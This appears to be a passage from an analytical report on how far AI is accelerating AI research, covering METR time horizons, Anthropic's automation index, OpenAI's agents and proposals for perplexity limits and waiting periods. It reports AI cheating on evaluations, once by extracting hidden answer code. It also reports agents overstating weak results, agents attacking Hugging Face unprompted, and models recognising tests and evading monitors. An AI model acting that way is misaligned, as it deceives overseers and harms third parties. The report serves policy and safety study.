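The extra code also needed review. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that the company later had to undo did not rise, which is mildly reassuring, but that measure would miss many kinds of defect. An AI company that shifted review to AI in the same way would be relying on it to catch code that an AI had sabotaged.

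Much of the gain can disappear between writing code and releasing a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Commits, which are saved sets of changes to code, rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with autonomous agents as well. With all three, the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total use did not rise.

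Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to the steps that people still have to do. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. If the two count equally, this corresponds to

output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3).

If human effort stays at 1, doubling AI effort from 1 to 2 raises output by 21%, and no further increase in AI effort can bring the total gain above 26%. The square-root formula used earlier, which has an elasticity of 1, gives a 41% gain for the same doubling and has no upper limit.

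Research inside an AI company may lose less of the gain than app development does, because a new app needs users, who have limited time, while a better training method is useful as soon as it works. But researchers still need compute to find that method. Even if pull requests were a perfect measure of research labour, a 1.46-fold increase in them would make software progress only about 1.2 times as fast under the square-root formula, and total AI progress about 1.1 times as fast.

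METR's study of Anthropic came closer to measuring progress itself, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out how much the result depends on the analysis. The estimate is about 1.9, but it varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. A threshold of two therefore needs a rule, set before anyone sees the results, for which analysis to use.

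### Time horizons

Testing a model directly requires neither volunteers who give up AI nor a company's records. METR's main measure of this kind is the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the time people need. The curve can be written as

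chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of four hours and b equal to 2 would complete 80% of two-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives 80% horizons, which would be two hours in this example. The hours describe how long the task takes a person, and the model may finish much sooner.

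The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and later measurements put the doubling time at about four months. But each doubling does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

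METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the set of tasks it used until November 2026. Those tasks take people from a few minutes to about a day. If a model completes most of the longest ones, the curve crosses 50% at a task length for which METR has little or no data, so a few successes or failures can change the estimate a lot.

Cheating makes the estimate even less certain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts such attempts:

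| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do, and leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data on several of the longest tasks. METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of competing models and could not fully automate AI research.

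Regulators could not have applied the forum proposal to halt at a two-month horizon, or roughly 330 to 350 hours of work, to this model with any confidence. The model's horizon could be 11.3 hours, which is about five doublings short of the trigger, or 20 months at the recent pace, or it could be more than 270 hours, in which case the model may already have reached the trigger. A rule could resolve this by specifying METR's usual method, but that method gives a shorter horizon to a model that cheats more, so a developer could delay the halt by leaving the cheating uncorrected.

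Longer tasks would help, and METR added some on 20 November 2026. It estimates that they would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The length of a two-month task is also hard to establish. Timing three people on one task at $150 an hour each would cost about $150,000, so a set of 20 tasks would cost about $3 million. A government or a leading AI company could afford that, but it would have to order the tests well before it needed the results. For now, a two-month horizon is too uncertain to be the only trigger for a halt.

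A longer set of tasks would not settle whether the horizon applies to ordinary research work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that tests favour tidy tasks because a program can mark them automatically. He compares forecasts based on METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its internal tasks, where the 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. The comparison uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published the same detail.

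### Research that no program can mark

METR's November update includes tasks that call for more judgement, and models did worse on them. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole research projects. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from the data a tabular model was trained on. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use, and chips for experiments. The original authors then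 graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised most of the project's collaborators, who had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The agents' early hypotheses also resembled those of the original authors. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them quickly and presented the weak negative results as findings.

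In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. In the other, the agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and, with about 110 hours left, never tried a fundamentally new one. AI reviewers raised many of the objections the human experts later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, most of the same failures appeared, although that agent used up its budget in just over two days.

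Two projects are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach, though that preference is unlikely to explain failures as basic as drawing broad conclusions from a few weak tests. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Claude Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the result is a lower bound on what AI can do now.

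The method is best suited to thresholds that depend on what a model can do, such as OpenAI's superhuman research scientist or Anthropic's test of replacing all its research staff. Independent researchers could repeat it with each new model if they could find unpublished questions and experts willing to spend days grading the answers. The July results suggest that neither model tested was close to either threshold. They are much weaker evidence about a threshold based on the pace of research, because AI can speed up research projects by doing the engineering, even if it never produces a publishable idea.

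## What Anthropic and OpenAI report about AI in their own research

Outside tests can show what a model can do, but only the companies can see how much of their own research AI already does. Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed figures on this in 2026. Most of these figures measure how much work AI does, whereas most acceleration thresholds depend on how fast AI improves.

### Code, speed and judgement at Anthropic

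Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase that May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The figure counts only lines that reach production. The company's leaders have claimed 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

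Engineers may write more code themselves than before even when Claude writes most of the total. If an engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 now merges 800, and Claude wrote 80% of them, the other 160 lines are still more than the engineer's daily total in 2024. The number written by hand is lower than 160, because software generates some code automatically and Anthropic's records miss some of Claude's work. Nobody can convert Claude's share into time saved without knowing how much the total grew. The share also has little room left to rise, however much research speeds up.

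Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. That is a lot of human work, but the fixes sped up research only as much as those errors had been slowing it down.

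A later Anthropic study compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who didn't, and found that the adopters' code output rose sharply, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. The comparison helps separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, though the keenest engineers may have adopted agents first.

Anthropic also asks each new model to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. Because the task is the same for every model, it allows a cleaner comparison between models than surveys or code counts do.

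The 52-fold result does not mean that AI makes research, or even training, 52 times faster. Anthropic notes that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The code that trains the company's large models presumably leaves much less. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, a real 52-fold gain would equal about three and a half years of progress.

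Claude also does well on some open-ended problems if someone supplies a clear score. Anthropic asked a group of agents to work out how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

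Choosing what to do next is harder for the models. Anthropic took 129 moments at which its researchers had gone off course and asked Claude for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, this evaluator preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a quarter of a researcher's decisions were poor, Mythos Preview would do better on about 0.25 × 64% + 0.75 × 20% = 31% of all decisions. It would then be a poor replacement for the researcher, though still useful for a second opinion.

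### The R&D Automation Index

In September, Anthropic published a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its R&D Automation Index, still a prototype, uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where people have none. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the top three levels:

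- At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, AI "leads" by doing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI finds a problem, decides what work it needs, builds and tests a solution, and deploys it without a person.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

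To build the index, Anthropic sampled 20% of activity each week in July, and an agent running Claude catalogued the tasks, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*. The agent drew on work records, Slack messages and other documents. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that it found about 15,000 tasks, which Anthropic sorted into 542 categories of varying detail, 378 of them at the finest. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

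The most obvious weakness is that Claude does the rating. A second copy can catch careless mistakes, but it may apply the same standard as the first for what counts as leading. The records may also favour AI, because an agent logs every step while a researcher who works out an idea on a walk may leave no trace. Outsiders could check the ratings fairly cheaply. If independent experts rated 400 randomly chosen tasks and put 26% of them at AL4, the sampling margin of error would be only about four percentage points. Anthropic plans to let independent assessors, called embedded evaluators, monitor these measures with access like that of its own risk teams.

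The steep rise is also partly a product of the scale, because a task counts towards the 26% only once a person supervises it without directing it closely. If many tasks were just short of that point in February, a modest improvement in the models could have moved them all past it within a few months. About two-thirds of the work was at AL3 in August, so the share at AL4 could jump again without a comparable increase in the pace of research.

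Anthropic published figures with the index showing that, in a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development and about 12% of the power used for AI-driven research, according to Mint. Davidson had suggested having AI use more than twice as much compute on alignment as on capabilities. Anthropic's AI-driven research used roughly seven times as much compute on other work as on safety, though the company says safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, IT之家 reports.

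People at Anthropic see very little of what its AI agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agents took it and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of them to people.

### OpenAI's research intern

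In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI published data on its researchers' use of AI and announced that it had reached its goal, set the previous autumn, of having an "automated research intern". The intern does well-defined tasks, while people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

The ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to each human workday dates from mid-August. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. The ratio is a poor guide to the typical researcher's use, because a few people use agents far more than everyone else. The median researcher was using more than $600 of model time a day at OpenAI's public prices, while the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. A chart from the post, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, shows the median rising from roughly $150 in July to four times that by late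 August, though nobody has claimed that research sped up by the same factor.

In August, agents in Anthropic's research organisations worked about 19 hours for each hour of human work, according to Financial Express. That is six times OpenAI's ratio, but it is hardly evidence that Anthropic's research was six times as fast. Anthropic may run more agents in parallel, or the two companies may differ in how they count agents started by other agents. Hours an agent spends on a dead end also count as much as hours spent on a discovery.

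The number of experiments per active experimenter, which is closer to a measure of research output, reached a record at OpenAI in August, in data going back to January 2025. But OpenAI points out that its computing power had also grown a great deal. A company that doubled its chips and kept the same staff could double its experiments per person without any help from AI. To isolate AI's contribution, OpenAI would have to compare teams with similar compute but different access to agents.

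OpenAI also tracked whether agents succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them. Another AI agent judged the results and estimated how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

That figure does not show how much time the agents saved, because an intervention could be a one-line correction or an afternoon's work. The time saved also depends on how often the agents fail. Suppose a task takes a person six hours, and supervising an agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the agent succeeds half the time and the person does the failed tasks by hand, each task takes an average of 0.5 + 0.5 × 6 = 3.5 hours of the person's time, a speed-up of 1.7. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, the average falls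 to 1.7 hours and the speed-up rises to 3.5. OpenAI could make its data much more useful by publishing the human time spent on each task, including the failures.

Some of OpenAI's less formal evidence is more persuasive. Researchers now ask for less help in one of the main internal technical support channels, and one team stopped holding help sessions because so few people came. In these cases AI seems to have removed a real delay. High-level planning is still a tiny part of what agents write for OpenAI's researchers. That measure understates how much planning matters, since a decision to abandon a project can fit in one sentence. But it is consistent with the company's statement that people still set the direction.

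Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a superhuman research scientist is the leading indicator that would oblige the company to halt. The automated researcher would not have to be superhuman, but it would be much closer to that level than the intern is. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and argues that the law should require companies to track their progress towards it publicly.

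### Whether progress sped up too

Ramez Naam, the technologist who criticised METR's time-horizon chart, argued in September that automation had increased but progress had not sped up. This is a fair challenge, because if models improve faster when AI leads a larger share of the research, a rise in that share from under 1% to 26% in six months should have had some visible effect. Naam's later comparison, which found that models improved more slowly on OpenAI's internal tasks than METR's chart implied, also supports his argument.

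The main reply is that public data leave out the newest models. thezvi, who believes that progress has sped up, concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a steady pace apart from one jump at Mythos. METR's study of Anthropic included three models that finished training between July and October and were still unreleased in early November, according to HeadTopics' *Why a new report on Anthropic automating AI development is alarming researchers*. With them included, Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

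This is good evidence that Naam's conclusion does not hold for Anthropic's benchmark scores, but weaker evidence about research as a whole. NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR warned the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress. Naam's evidence concerns ordinary work at OpenAI rather than benchmark scores at Anthropic, so both findings could be right.

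Timing also weakens his argument. Research done in August goes into models that finish training weeks or months later, so the models the public could use in September relied mostly on research from when Claude led far less of it.

The effect of automation may also have been too small to detect. Suppose AI had fully automated 26% of researchers' working time and nothing else. The same staff would get 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as much done. Under the square-root formula used earlier, with total progress split evenly between software and compute, software progress would be about 1.16 times as fast and total progress about 1.08 times as fast. METR's range for Anthropic's acceleration, which thezvi gives as about 1.3 to 3, is much too wide for a change of 8% to be detectable. Both a steady public trend and a steep rise in the index are therefore weak evidence of how much automation speeds up progress.

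### Why 90% automation might not double the pace

Anthropic compares its situation to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which says that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole. The company has already found that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and that its staff have far more new ideas than they can pursue.

The index allows a rough estimate of this, if its shares correspond to shares of working time. Suppose tasks that AI leads take people a tenth as long as before, tasks where AI collaborates take two-thirds as long, and the rest take as long as before. With AI leading 26% of the work and collaborating on 64%, a job that used to take 100 hours of human time would take 2.6 + 42.7 + 10 = 55.3 hours. Researchers would then be 1.8 times as productive, but total AI progress would be less than 1.2 times as fast.

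If AI leads the whole 90%, the job takes 9 + 10 = 19 hours. Researchers are then more than five times as productive, but total progress is only about 1.6 times as fast. More than half of their time now goes to the 10% done without AI. To double total progress, they would have to be nine times as productive and finish the job in about 11 hours. The part done without AI takes 10 of those hours, which would leave about one hour for work that used to take 90.

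Automation on this scale would also raise the pace of progress only once. After AI had taken over the 90%, progress would speed up again only if AI started on the remaining tasks, got better at those it already did, or had more computing power for its experiments. That is why Anthropic's threshold requires signs of even greater acceleration as well as a doubling of the pace. In August, when Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code, the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

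METR's autumn study gives some reason to expect these limits to loosen. HeadTopics reports that it found no clear bottlenecks or diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thorough it was or what it ruled out. The twelvefold productivity gain that staff reported was roughly double what staff using Mythos 5 had reported a few months earlier. According to TecnoAndroid, Anthropic also compared its staff's tasks with those they did in January and found no increase in entirely new kinds of work for people. This is weak evidence that automation will continue, because the comparison would miss a bottleneck in an existing task, such as code review, that takes up more of the day.

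The staff's twelvefold estimate is roughly consistent with METR's estimate that progress is 1.9 times as fast. If labour did rise twelvefold, the formula gives total progress about 2.2 times as fast, and if staff overestimated by a factor of two, it gives about 1.7. This doesn't test the formula, because METR compared Anthropic with its own recent past, when AI was already helping, rather than with a company that had no AI. But very large reported productivity gains are compatible with a rate of progress that has only about doubled.

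OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink, and it may become the tightest limit as AI takes over more of the labour. Researchers readily put spare compute to use after the company introduced new security rules for Astra. In the week after the rules took effect on 7 August, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, while those allocated to other models rose by 17%, making up for about 85% of the loss. These percentages imply that Astra-class work had used about a quarter of the chips and that total use fell by only about 2%.

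The projects that took over the chips were probably less valuable than the ones they replaced, so research may have slowed by more than 2%. Even so, restricting only the model that crossed a threshold could leave most of a company's research running. To slow the research itself, the restriction would have to cover how the company uses the freed compute.

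## OpenAI's proposal to set limits by perplexity

OpenAI has also proposed a limit based on how capable a model is, regardless of how quickly the company got there. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would agree on a score and promise not to go past it until they had reached a specified milestone in monitoring their models.

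### How perplexity works

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose a model gives the right next word a probability of one half, and then gives the right word after that a probability of one quarter. Its perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the two probabilities:

perplexity = 1 / √(½ × ¼) = √8 ≈ 2.83.

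A perplexity of 2.83 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 2.83 equally likely words. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is 1.04 in this example and 0 for a perfect predictor, so lower scores are better.

OpenAI measures a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict a huge collection of text. The score doesn't include post-training, the later stages that turn the model into an assistant or a reasoning model. The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of the training data.

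Pachocki links several scores to the abilities that appeared with them. The table's middle column shows the typical (geometric mean) probability a model assigns to the correct token. This assumes the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual for this measure.

| Log-perplexity | Probability given to the right token | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
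| 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further "transformative" abilities, which Pachocki expects but can't name |

### Why limit the level

Pachocki thinks pretraining creates a model's abilities and later work mostly draws them out. For example, GPT-4 could already make good use of reasoning in writing, and OpenAI then trained models to do it well. A model that predicts text better may therefore have abilities nobody has tested for. Tests of particular skills also go out of date, and those researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely no longer useful for GPT-4.

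He also argues that the measure works regardless of how much of the research AI does. A speed threshold needs a baseline, and usually a judgement about whether AI caused the speed-up, but a limit of 0.70 applies whether the company took six months or six years to reach it, and whether people or AI found the algorithms. Developers can also follow the score during training and stop before it reaches the limit, whereas a lab using Davidson's 18-month measurement confirms a doubling only after it has happened.

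Pachocki worries about AI making major discoveries in pretraining algorithms before it does all the research, the stage that much of the debate about automation concerns. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when it switched to a model that scored about 0.76, which began producing one important result after another. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts that safety research would keep up. If AI made those discoveries while doing only 2% of a company's research tasks, a measure of automation such as Anthropic's index would hardly change, but the next model's perplexity would fall sharply.

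The comparison with mathematics is weak in one respect, because people can check a proof without running an experiment but have to test a new training method on scarce chips. Pachocki acknowledges that his field relies more on experiments, but says that researchers have often missed simple ideas for years. That makes a sudden run of discoveries plausible, though it gives little reason to expect one in any particular year.

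### Speed shows up in the scores too

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's scores for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. For log-perplexity to fall from 0.76 to the range where Pachocki expects new abilities would take roughly three years at the old rate and five or six months at the new one.

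A sevenfold acceleration doesn't show that OpenAI has crossed the fivefold threshold at which it promises to halt. The multiple is large because pretraining had been improving unusually slowly. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they came out almost three years apart, because OpenAI made nearly all its progress in those years through post-training.

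OpenAI attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and partly to automation. A speed-up with those causes would not count under Davidson's or Anthropic's threshold, but a limit on capability level would still apply.

Some of the acceleration may not be real. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is an artifact of the measurement, although Mowshowitz doubts it. One possible cause is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the new tokenizer splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens and OpenAI didn't correct for this. Each token then covers more text and is harder to predict, so a model as good as GPT-4 would score 0.91/0.9 = 1.01. A later model that scored 0.91 would look no better than GPT-4, even though it improved on GPT-4 by more than GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5.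 The graph would then show too little progress before 2026, which would make the recent fall look steeper by comparison.

Cotra welcomes the disclosure, calls perplexity a natural metric to build limits around, and hopes other companies will publish theirs. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic and Google to publish their scores even if scores can't yet be compared between companies, because the trend within one company's models is informative by itself. He also reports that Anthropic prefers tests of capabilities but has not named a specific alternative.

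### What developers would promise

Pachocki wants an industry standard that sets a first limit and specifies what developers must achieve before passing it. His example is developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or other models read an AI's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He expects today's checks to get worse as models improve, partly because models will more often recognise when they are being tested. He also wants developers to agree on how to test models in the 0.68–0.70 range by the time anyone first uses one.

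OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November, Anews reports. In the statement OpenAI published, they support using perplexity "alongside other evaluations" to set shared thresholds. They think the first test should be monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing and why.

They also want to limit how far superintelligence exceeds people, even if developers align it perfectly, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. Pachocki did not ask for this limit. It could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Perplexity alone can't define such a limit, because it doesn't usefully compare models with people. A programmer might be bad at guessing the next token of a program and still be able to write the program.

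Pachocki, Altman and Brockman do not give a number for the first limit or say who would verify the scores or enforce the limit. The 0.68–0.70 range is a forecast of where new abilities will appear. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, reports that three OpenAI employees responded to early criticism by saying they weren't making a specific proposal. The proposal is therefore a starting point for negotiation, and no company could yet violate it.

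The milestone is as vague as the number. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find a way to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. If he is right, a strict milestone would make the halt indefinite, and companies would be tempted to settle for an easy one. They could reduce that temptation by agreeing on a test in advance, such as requiring a new monitor to catch a stated share of sabotage attempts by a model trained to evade it.

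### Comparing scores and catching cheats

Pachocki admits that scores are hard to compare between companies, which train and test their models on different data. Their tokenizers also differ. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers Anthropic's perplexity per token.

Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms for all its tokens add up to 104 for each model. If one company's tokenizer splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other's into 160, the models score 0.80 and 0.65, so only the second falls below a limit of 0.70. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, and the OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for it isn't hard.

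Developers would still need a common test set. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could make one fairly easily. The test set probably shouldn't be OpenAI's code, because OpenAI's models may have learned the company's coding habits from similar code and would then look more capable than equally good models from other developers.

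Cheating is harder to deal with, because a limit gives companies a reason to want bad scores. Larsen and colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it complies with every limit. Auditors would notice that, but a company could cheat more subtly. It could take a model that would score 0.65 and train it to give the right token a probability of one in a million in 1% of cases. Those cases would add about 0.14, so the model would score about 0.78 and appear to be well within a limit that bars scores below 0.70.

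To catch this, auditors would have to read the company's training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Some honest changes would also be hard to classify, such as training models to predict several tokens at once. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage of the score would be easy, but thinks most other plausible measures are easier to game.

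### Abilities the score misses

Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to build models with perplexity much below GPT-4's, OpenAI could still have built nearly everything it released up to GPT-5.2, including its reasoning models.

Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone may already be enough to turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. That researcher could then probably build smarter AI despite the limit. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would require a halt at that point, but rival companies have made no equivalent promise. Pachocki answers that the limits should also use other measurements, but he doesn't name any, and choosing them would bring back many of the difficulties that a single score was meant to avoid.

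One defence of limiting perplexity is that limits on computing power alone would miss even more. Mowshowitz quotes a comment from a METR staff member, who points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A cap on compute would miss those gains, whereas a better pretraining algorithm lowers perplexity even on the same chips.

In *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, O'Shei (2026) objects that perplexity doesn't show what an agent would do with access to real systems. He would rather test whether models complete tasks and respect limits on their access. Pachocki accepts that the score doesn't correspond directly to any task, and that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. He sees this as a reason to have a limit, because tests of particular tasks cover only the dangers someone has thought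 of. His argument is a good reason to be careful about going lower, but it doesn't establish whether developers should stop at 0.74 or 0.70.

They also don't know how low the score can go. Nobody could predict every token of a program, so the minimum is above zero. Pachocki expects small improvements to matter more as models approach it. If the minimum is 0.50, going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 27% of the error that a better model could still avoid. If it is 0.65, the same step removes 64%. Evenly spaced limits could therefore permit much larger jumps in ability as scores approach the minimum.

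The floor and the lack of a link to tasks both make it hard to decide when a limit should start to apply. Larsen and colleagues aren't very worried about either problem, because they think developers should slow down now.

### Research continues behind the limit

A limit on models does not by itself slow research. While it held, companies could use their existing models to help find better algorithms, and save those algorithms for later. If a company's algorithms became three times as efficient each year, it could get nine times as much out of the same chips as soon as a two-year limit ended. Anyone who stole the algorithms, or a company that broke the agreement, could make the same jump sooner.

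Larsen and colleagues consider this a significant drawback, but they still support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance. The jump does net harm only if its harm outweighs the benefit of the time gained, and developers could make it smaller by relaxing the limit gradually. Larsen and colleagues would favour the proposal much more if the agreement also restricted research on pretraining algorithms. Stein-Perlman considers it fundamentally wrong to slow AI by restricting which models companies may create. He would rather cap computing power or, failing that, make companies wait before they use new models.

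## Waiting periods before new models may be used in AI research

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that American law bar companies from using a new frontier model to help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. A company could still train and sell the model. His proposal is close to Stein-Perlman's second choice, which is to make companies wait before they use new models.

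A waiting period does not require measuring how much AI has sped up research. Even METR, with its access to Anthropic, couldn't establish whether progress had doubled, but anyone with the company's records could check whether 60 days had passed.

### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. According to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026), two things had changed his mind. AI was doing more and more of the work on its own successors, and this could soon outpace people's ability to understand and control it. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei thought that within six months to a year, stronger agents might be able to take control of the whole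 internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

In his second essay, Amodei outlines a law with five principles. Three cover risk assessments, mandatory testing, and embedded evaluators. The fourth is the waiting period, which he calls a speed limit. He considers it unremarkable for models to do jobs such as writing code to filter data, as they have at Anthropic for years, but he thinks no company should attempt full recursive self-improvement. He proposes the waiting period as a way to draw a line between the two.

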